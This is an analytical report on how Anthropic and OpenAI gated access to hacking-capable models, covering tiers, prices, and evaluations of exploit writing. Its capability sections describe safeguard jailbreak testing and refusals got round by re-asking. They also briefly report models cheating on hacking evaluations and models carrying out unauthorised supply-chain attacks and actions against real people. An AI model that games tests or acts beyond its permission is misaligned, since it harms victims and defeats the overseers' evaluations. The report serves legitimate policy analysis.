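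The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Fable 5 did not give the public the abilities in question. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls Fable 5 a first step that made the model broadly available "while blocking dual-use cyber work". In June the company had described safeguards precise enough to separate helpful security work from harmful work, but it released Fable 5 with cruder ones that stop much of both. Anthropic had named a condition in advance and did keep the dangerous abilities from the public. This is evidence for the safety explanation, but only modest evidence, because the company alone judged whether the condition was met.

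### The terms of Project Glasswing

The Glasswing announcement names Anthropic itself and eleven other organisations as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Nine of the eleven sell computing products or security services that other organisations depend on, and the other two are a bank and a non-profit foundation. Nearly all are both important to defence and rich, so the list fits either a safety or a commercial explanation. Google competes with Anthropic, but its inclusion is only weak evidence of a safety motive because it also resells Anthropic's models. Outsiders can infer even less from the more than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic described only as builders or maintainers of critical software infrastructure.

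In June Anthropic explained more clearly how it chose participants. The roughly 150 new organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is defensive and does not refer to ability to pay. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new participants, so nobody outside can check how it applied the criterion.

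Participants paid nothing at first, because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits, an average of up to $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations. After that, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). At those rates, $2 million pays for 16 billion tokens of output or 80 billion of input. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, which is based on prices it sets itself, and they get partners used to a product they may later buy.

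The $4 million in donations is much smaller than the sum given in credits, but it is better evidence of concern for defence. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to the security organisations Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. Unlike the credits, this money could pay people to check and repair flaws, and the recipients did not have to spend it on Claude.

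The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, examine compiled programs, secure devices and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Many of these companies would presumably also have paid to use such a strong programming model for ordinary software development, and a seller interested only in revenue would have let them.

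Danger does not fully explain this limit either. If Anthropic trusted a bank's security team with a tool for breaking into computers, it had little to fear from the same bank using the model to write accounting software. The limit does have some safety benefits, since having fewer employees use the model lowers the risk of a leak, and unusual activity is easier to spot when everyone is doing the same kind of work. But it also reduces demand, so a shortage of computing capacity would explain it at least as well.

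Partners were to share information and good practice only "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on lessons learned and flaws fixed. It expected partners to scan open-source software as well as their own, but the announcement set no deadline for telling maintainers what they found.

### Who was left out, and Anthropic's answers

All eleven outside launch partners are American organisations. Independent security researchers had no dedicated route to Mythos Preview, although those who maintained open-source software could apply through the Claude for Open Source programme. In its announcement, Anthropic promised other professionals a Cyber Verification Program, which would exempt them from the new safeguards on its Opus models but would not give them access to Mythos Preview.

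Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The company was working on a formal admission scheme but gave no timetable. Lobbying is to be expected when a valuable product has no public entry requirements, and it does not show that Anthropic favoured large customers. But without such requirements, an applicant turned away in those months could not have shown that the company had broken its own rules.

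Anthropic first responded by expanding access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the June group included organisations in Australia, Canada, Japan, India, South Korea and several European countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the same newspaper as saying that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Anthropic said it would expand much further abroad in future and give priority to essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

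Anthropic also conceded most of the critics' point about numbers, writing that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had them in June, no more than about one in a thousand of those. The company expected other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. On that forecast, nearly everyone who needed the tools had at most a year to get them before attackers might have them too.

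In August Anthropic argued that the main risk comes from direct access, which lets a user steer the model towards harmful ends, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a finished result such as a patch. It therefore put Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never gives the model instructions. Security vendors were to build Mythos 5 into their own products in the same way.

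This is a sensible way to limit danger, and it also sells products. Claude Security was open to customers on Claude Enterprise plans, so defenders had to buy a business subscription to use it, whatever their role. Anthropic charged for the scans as ordinary usage, with no extra fee. In the same post it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, which offered some help to defenders who could not pay. Independent researchers still could not query the model directly.

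The third answer came on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing and the verification scheme into one programme with published tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The table draws on Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
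| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 | None |

Applicants for the middle tier must document their competence. A testing firm can show a recent credit for discovering a published flaw, a recognised accreditation or membership of a professional body. A small firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and recent proof of work. A company's internal team must show, among other things, that its employer runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews top-tier applications with the US government.

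None of these requirements depends on how much the applicant spends. A small firm with two good security testers can meet them, but a company with no testers fails however rich it is. An individual can enter the lowest tier with an ordinary paid subscription. On paper, Anthropic was now selecting by role and turning away some customers who would pay, which is hard to explain by revenue alone. It did not guarantee admission, even to applicants with all the listed evidence.

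The programme favours existing members in two ways. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for the models they already used. Newcomers must show that they are authorised to test systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, and Anthropic recommends the lowest tier for most operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already vetted the Glasswing members, so it may have seen no need to vet them again. But early partners, many of them large customers, kept a level of access that a similar company applying in October might not get.

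Companies need separate approval to use Mythos for clients' security work, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers instruct the model themselves. Refusing these products loses Anthropic some sales, which would fit a concern about misuse, but it also keeps rivals from using Mythos to build a more flexible competitor to Claude Security.

Individual researchers remain the worst served of the groups Anthropic admits. They can now use Mythos models, but they cannot apply for Red Team Access, the tier that covers penetration testing and exploit development, however good their record. When Anthropic ran the same 50 attack exercises under each tier's safeguards, its systems blocked 46 of them at some point under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. A company worried about danger has a reason to exclude individuals from the Red Team tier, because an organisation can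 supervise its testers and an individual works alone, but a company that cared only about large contracts would exclude them too.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI admitted individuals to Trusted Access for Cyber from the start. They verify their identity online. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, reports that this involves a photograph of a government document, which the company Persona processes. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that a business can request access for a whole team through its OpenAI representative. Both individuals and teams then use OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer blocks on security work. Customers who want a cyber-permissive model must apply for a higher tier and provide further proof that they are defenders.

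In May OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated three levels of access with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit to confirm that a repair succeeds, and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and explains how to run it, but refuses if the user asks to try it on a live website. Given that request, GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack, runs it against a test server and reports what it obtained.

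OpenAI required stronger verification for the top level, which was meant for penetration testing and similar specialised work. From 1 June, individual users of the most permissive models also had to turn on account protections that resist phishing, in which thieves trick people into giving up their passwords. Stolen credentials would defeat any identity check, so the requirement follows directly from the safety explanation. It also costs little, and few serious customers would object to it.

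OpenAI did little at this stage to present the restricted model as the better product. It said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5 and might not outperform it on every test. It recommended that most security teams start with GPT-5.5 under trusted access. The *Cyber Safety* page, written while the scheme was a pilot, says that OpenAI aimed for very few users to need trusted access. A company trying to move customers to a premium tier would be unlikely to discourage them like this.

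The evidence that restricted access is a safety measure is weaker for the later models in Daybreak's Red tier. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Cyber was better than its general model at most security work, which gave firms a reason to want the restricted version for its quality as well as its permissiveness. That gives OpenAI a better basis for charging a premium.

The two companies differed most sharply over who should choose the defenders. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company promised clear, objective criteria and checks that would become more automatic over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

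Yet in the same post, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted. The principle fits the lower level, where anyone who passes an identity check can enter. At the top level, a customer could only "express interest" and wait for OpenAI's decision. The post did not list the evidence that would secure admission, whereas Anthropic's help page did six months later. By October, Anthropic had therefore published the more detailed admission rules, although it had begun with the more closed programme.

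OpenAI's early admissions do not seem to have depended only on who could pay. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* reports that US government agencies could not use the model at launch, although they are large customers with plenty to defend. OpenAI said it was still discussing their access and would put it through internal safety reviews. OpenAI also said it had let two public bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, test the model's abilities and safeguards. It named companies such as US Bank and the security firm Zscaler as participants in its scheme. Delaying government access may have cost OpenAI some revenue, but probably not for long.

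In February OpenAI committed $10 million in free usage credits, a tenth of the maximum Anthropic later committed, and invited applications from teams with a record of repairing open-source software and critical infrastructure. By April it had also provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. The announcements of GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber do not include a price for either model, so it is unclear from them whether approved customers paid a premium.

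### OpenAI's danger ratings and its restrictions

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written scale for hacking ability before it restricted anything. Its Preparedness Framework rated GPT-5.4 "High" for cyber capability, yet OpenAI sold that model to the public. In its April post, OpenAI said that existing safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad deployment, and that it expected versions of them to suffice for its next, stronger models. It said that only models trained to be more permissive needed a more restricted release. The "High" rating called for safeguards, and OpenAI limited access to the version with looser ones.

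This is close to what the theory of structured access recommends. After rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical", OpenAI went further and restricted abilities of the general model itself. Restrictions tightened as the company's published danger rating rose. A company with purely commercial motives would have no particular reason to tie restrictions to the ratings, unless it adjusted the ratings to suit its product plans. OpenAI assigns the ratings itself, so its documents cannot rule this out.

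The framework explains less about admission, since a danger rating does not settle whether a bank, a volunteer or a government agency should have the permissive version. OpenAI also reserved some freedom on timing. In the April post, it argues that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold", because customers can already get stronger results from existing models by letting them work longer. That is a reasonable point about security, but it also means OpenAI could introduce a new restriction without a new rating.

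Neither company followed a written rule at every step from assessing the danger to choosing the customers. Anthropic withheld an entire model although no rule required it to, while OpenAI had a rule and applied it mainly to versions whose safeguards it had deliberately relaxed. The safety explanation predicts a threshold set in advance, and OpenAI's practice comes closer to that. Anthropic made the larger commercial sacrifice, at least from April to June, when the public could not buy its best model in any form.

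### One model sold as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach on 9 June with the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes in the system card as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards against high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with Glasswing members.

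When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had set the safeguards conservatively, so they also caught some harmless requests. Programmers who did no security work would seldom notice, but penetration testers would lose much of their reason to buy the model.

A restriction this narrow is consistent with both versioning and caution. The block on biology is slight evidence that Anthropic was worried about danger, because restricting biologists would have gained it little if it had designed Fable 5 only to push security firms towards Mythos 5. But Anthropic may also have had a second premium market in mind. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company's vetted partners for Mythos 5.1 included some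 in the life sciences by September.

The split also allowed a price comparison. Mythos Preview had no public version, so its high price could have reflected either expensive computing or a premium for exclusivity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that both new models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was 60% less than Mythos Preview and twice the price of Opus 4.8.

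Anthropic's own pages confirm the prices of the public Fable models more clearly than those of the restricted Mythos models. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50, and Axios reports that its base price had not changed since June. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Mythos 5 separately, as a model with limited availability, but this report takes its price of $10 and $50 from Constellation Research. For the next generation, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a cut to $8 and $40, and the cloud-cost company CloudZero reports the same prices for Mythos 5.2.

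The last column of the table applies these prices to an invented job that uses 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

| Model | Who could buy it | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing participants | $25 / $125 | $500 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anyone | $5 / $25 | $100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | $10 / $50 | $200 |
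| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved users | $10 / $50 | $200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | $8 / $40 | $160 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved users | $8 / $40 | $160 |

If the reports are right, Anthropic charged no premium per token for the restricted version. This counts against the simplest commercial explanation, in which the seller limits the public version to charge professionals more for the full one. Anthropic did charge twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, but anyone could buy Fable 5, so Anthropic did not need to vet customers to charge more for a stronger model.

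Equal list prices do not rule out a commercial benefit. A security team searching millions of lines of code with a model uses far more tokens than an office worker, so access to Mythos 5 may bring in large orders at the ordinary rate. The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens it uses. CloudZero cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2 cost about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting, although each token was cheaper. Access may also lead a company to move its other work to Claude.

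Prices are not evidence for or against the remaining motives. A company that feared distillation could charge everyone the same and still exclude likely copiers, and one with too few chips could limit the number of users at any price. The fall from $25 to $10 is also ambiguous. It coincided with the release of a public version, when a premium for exclusivity should disappear, but Mythos 5 was also a new model and may have cost Anthropic less to run.

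### Private contracts and rejected applicants

Large customers often do not pay list prices. According to Anthropic's help page, companies with a committed contract must accept a "private offer" in their cloud provider's marketplace before they can use Mythos there. Such offers normally carry terms negotiated for one buyer, which could include discounts for hospitals or minimum spending that amounts to an entry fee. Customers could then pay different amounts despite the equal prices in the table, and public documents would not show the difference.

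The contracts would also show how binding the partners' duties were. A clause requiring a bank to report every flaw it found in open-source code would support the safety explanation far better than a general promise to share good practice. The announcements do not reproduce the contracts, which may be stricter than the public wording or may add nothing to it.

Details of rejected applicants would be even more useful, especially of rich ones with no defensive role. The companies' announcements and help pages do not record how many applicants they refused, or why. Refused security firms gain nothing by announcing that Anthropic or OpenAI did not trust them. Anthropic also lets applicants reapply after seven days, so a refusal may mean only that a certificate was missing. About 190 of the first 200 or so Glasswing organisations are unnamed, so outsiders cannot work out the pattern from those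 admitted either.

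## Capability tests of the withheld models

The safety explanation holds only if the withheld models were dangerous. If outside testers had found Claude Mythos Preview no better at hacking than models already on sale, Anthropic's stated reason would have been mistaken, even if its staff sincerely believed it. Evidence that the model is dangerous reveals less about motive, because the model that is best at security work is also the easiest to sell at a premium. Comparing Mythos Preview with human experts helps estimate how much harm it could do, but the share of that harm a restriction could prevent depends on what attackers could already buy or download.

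### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes results from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

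These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion takes many steps across several machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to control the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so these attempts barely tested its skill with industrial equipment.

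In May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. The newer Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Any customer could therefore buy a model that matched the underlying ability of April's Mythos Preview on this network. The gap between 6 and 3 is also weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is more capable than GPT-5.5, since two equally able models would differ by at least that much in roughly one comparison in four.

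AISI also estimated the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but the tasks had become too easy to measure by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit on the amount of text the model could process. Two developers had thus made a large jump within weeks of each other, which supports the claim of danger but not the idea that only Anthropic's model posed it.

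### Exploit writing against real software

The two models differ more clearly when the task is to attack real software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to build an exploit that runs code without permission. The benchmark therefore tests only whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack, not whether it can find one.

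With common protections switched off, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. The older GPT-5.4 managed 54, and no other model more than 15. The researchers then switched the protections on and repeated the successful tasks. Mythos Preview solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21, so Mythos Preview's total went from about 30% higher than GPT-5.5's to more than double it. On the Linux kernel, however, GPT-5.5 did better both without the protections (22 exploits to 12) and with them (8 to 3).

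Those totals count only exploits of the assigned flaw. The models often broke in through a different flaw, which would be just as useful to an attacker. If all break-ins are counted, Mythos Preview's lead with protections off shrinks to 226 against 210. Some of the extra successes may have relied on flaws already known in older versions of the software, so the smaller totals are the better measure of skill.

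Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the co-authors, but the academic co-authors designed the benchmark. Anthropic helped to run the Mythos Preview tests, and the model received instructions that the others did not. That could account for part of its lead.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested models on a harder target, Chrome's JavaScript engine with all the usual protections on. They gave the models 41 known flaws and the patch that fixed each one, and divided exploitation into 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview reached the last milestone on 18 flaws. None of the eight public models reached it under the same conditions, though GPT-5.5 did so once in OpenAI's own programming tool. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt on average, four times as much as GPT-5.5.

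The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own version of ExploitBench. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. These are percentages of all available milestones, including the easy ones, so they understate the differences in the most dangerous skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that a later Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, scored 32% but never reached the last milestone. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

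CAISI's other main cyber test, CTF-Archive, draws on 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, but the difference could be due to chance.

| Test | What the model starts with | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, May results | A foothold in a simulated network | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |
| CTF-Archive | A practice system to break into | 65.6% | 70.5% | CAISI |
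| ExploitBench, all milestones | A known flaw and its patch | 57.2% | 40.7% | CAISI |
| ExploitBench, last milestone | A known flaw and its patch | 18 of 41 flaws | 0 of 41 flaws | Lee and Brumley |
| ExploitGym, protections off | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | 157 of 898 flaws | 120 of 898 flaws | Wang and colleagues |
| ExploitGym, protections on | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | 45 flaws | 21 flaws | Wang and colleagues |

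The testers did not all use the same version of GPT-5.5. CAISI switched off OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and Wang and colleagues obtained similar exemptions through the companies' trusted-access schemes. Lee and Brumley used the ordinary public service for every model except Mythos Preview, so safeguards may have limited the performance of some of the public models.

When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, 88% of them before the model took its first action. The researchers used ordinary instructions and did not try to trick the filters, so a determined attacker might have got further. Even so, the GPT-5.5 that anyone could buy was much less useful for writing exploits than the version in the table.

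The danger therefore explains OpenAI's decision to withhold exploit writing better than it explains Anthropic's decision to withhold a whole model. The test scores are consistent with Anthropic's position in April that it still lacked suitable safeguards, but they can't confirm it.

### Whether small models could find the same flaws

Soon after Mythos Preview was announced, the security firm AISLE disputed its special status. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, described giving several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. AISLE's own flaw-finding system can run on models from different developers, so the firm benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model.

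All eight models in the main test recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, whereas Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that small open models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased.

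Fort gave the models only the faulty function, so they did not have to search for the flaw. He told them that the function processed data from the network and which value came from the sender, then asked them to assess its security. Each model answered once, without tools. Fort acknowledged that this did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. He argued that a well-designed system would narrow down the code first, and that Anthropic's set-up also ranked files by how exposed they were to attack.

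Results varied more on harder code. Only one of the eight models fully reconstructed the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and another classified the code as safe. Fort separately tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks vulnerable but is not. Several small models correctly classified it as safe, while many larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported a flaw.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the small models succeeded because Fort told them where to look and what to look for. Fort did tell them where to look. The claim that Fort told them what to look for is partly correct for the FreeBSD test, because naming the value that came from the sender was a strong hint, but Fort does not describe telling the models what the flaw was.

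Another critic, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models three times each on both versions. All six found the real flaw every time, but five also reported a flaw in the repaired code at least once, and three did so every time. In a search of a whole program, such false alarms could add a lot of work. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a model catches all ten but also flags half of the safe ones. Its developers would have to check about 5,000 reports. Fort accepted the problem and replied that the rest of the system has to filter out false alarms.

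AISLE also tried to answer the objection about searching in *System Over Model*, which describes a tool that scans a whole codebase without anyone first picking out the faulty part. AISLE reported that the tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with a model as small as the smallest in the first study. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the tool on about 50 files from one part of FreeBSD with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that. Searching 50 files is also a much smaller task than searching an entire operating system.

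A test by the security firm Semgrep also supports AISLE's view that the tools around a model matter. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that Semgrep had AI systems look for a common website flaw that exposes other users' records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%.

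AISLE has much less evidence about exploits. Fort asked the small models how they would overcome the main obstacle to attacking the FreeBSD flaw. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested plausible alternatives, but Fort did not test them. ExploitGym, by contrast, gave models tools and required working exploits. The open-weight GLM-5.1 exploited only 4 of its 898 flaws.

AISLE's work therefore weakens the claim that withholding Mythos Preview kept attackers from gaining the ability to find flaws, but has little effect on the same claim about exploits. It also suggests that the defenders Anthropic left out were probably harmed less than they would otherwise seem to be, because they need to find and repair flaws more often than to exploit them, and cheaper models could already do part of that work.

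### Newer models and the open-weight lag

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

The estimate comes from matching each open-weight model with an earlier closed model of similar ability. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by five months on the exercises and did worse on The Last Ones. AISI warned that these results do not predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, because the lag was measured against models that came before that jump.

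The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further in July, when Moonshot AI was preparing to release the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI found that it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after AISI had published the first success by any model. It averaged 17 steps, well short of the strongest American models' 28.5. By then, four publicly available closed models had also finished the network, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, so within a few months finishing it was no longer something only restricted models could do.

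In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own score of 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw. On ExploitBench, which also tests exploitation, GLM-5.3 trailed both American models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai first restricted the model to selected security partners, then released the weights after two weeks of safety testing with them. The estimated lag of four to seven months predates GLM-5.3. As of late October, the latest assessment of an open-weight model's hacking ability on AISI's list of publications was that of Kimi K3, so the current lag is uncertain.

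OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra extended the closed models' lead in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, partly supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the model. It concluded that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets, and Astra's evasion score of 52% was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

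Irregular's results justify treating Astra with care, but they do not confirm the threat to well-protected systems that the rating implies. OpenAI may have chosen the higher level as a precaution, or its own tests may have covered targets or working methods that Irregular's did not.

### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the tests do not penalise a model for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, and could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In June the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* also cautioned that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of how models perform in real use.

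Active defenders could substantially reduce an attacker's chance of success. If each attack has a 30% chance of success and the attacker can always start again, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. If each failed attempt also carries a 50% chance that the defenders lock the attacker out permanently, the figure falls to 46%. Even 46% would worry a network's owner, but the score of 3 in 10 is not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

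Other features of the tests understate the models' capabilities. AISI limited how much text a model could process in each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. In ExploitGym, it kept producing new exploits when Wang and colleagues extended the time from two hours to six. A well-funded attacker could pay to run a model for longer than the testers did.

Test scores are also uncertain because models can cheat. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for skills it may not have. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both include checks against this, which is a reason to trust their results somewhat more than a simple count of solved puzzles.

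The scores also don't measure dangers that arise without a malicious user. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. During a routine test at AISI itself, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, and AISI later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. Limiting the number of users gives a model fewer chances to do this, but checking their identity and purpose offers little protection, since a government testing institute would pass any such check.

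## Release timing, computing capacity and competition

Anthropic kept its most capable class of model from the public for nine weeks, from 7 April until it put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. During those weeks it improved its safeguards and gained computing capacity, and OpenAI started selling a strong rival, GPT-5.5. Danger, capacity and commercial advantage can each explain a release in early June, so the date alone is weak evidence of why Anthropic held the models back. Better evidence would come from checking which parts of the restriction Anthropic lifted, and whether the supposed cause of each part had gone away by then.

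### How ready the safeguards were

On 9 June Anthropic called its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release". A week earlier, it had written that no developer it knew of had yet built highly robust safeguards. Anthropic said it had accepted safeguards that blocked too much so that it could release the model sooner.

Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. Fable 5 had new classifiers, which in Anthropic's tests stopped it from making any progress on hacking tasks, though the testers did not try to evade them. The company also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that works for many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a brief test before the launch, and Anthropic conceded that preventing such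 jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people using them.

These results support Anthropic's claim that it had new safeguards to rely on in June, but they do not show that it needed nine weeks to build them. The company had run classifiers on earlier models, and blocking nearly all requests in a field is easier than separating good requests from bad, so perhaps it could have released a heavily restricted version in April. But it had said that month that it would try the safeguards on an Opus model first, which takes time.

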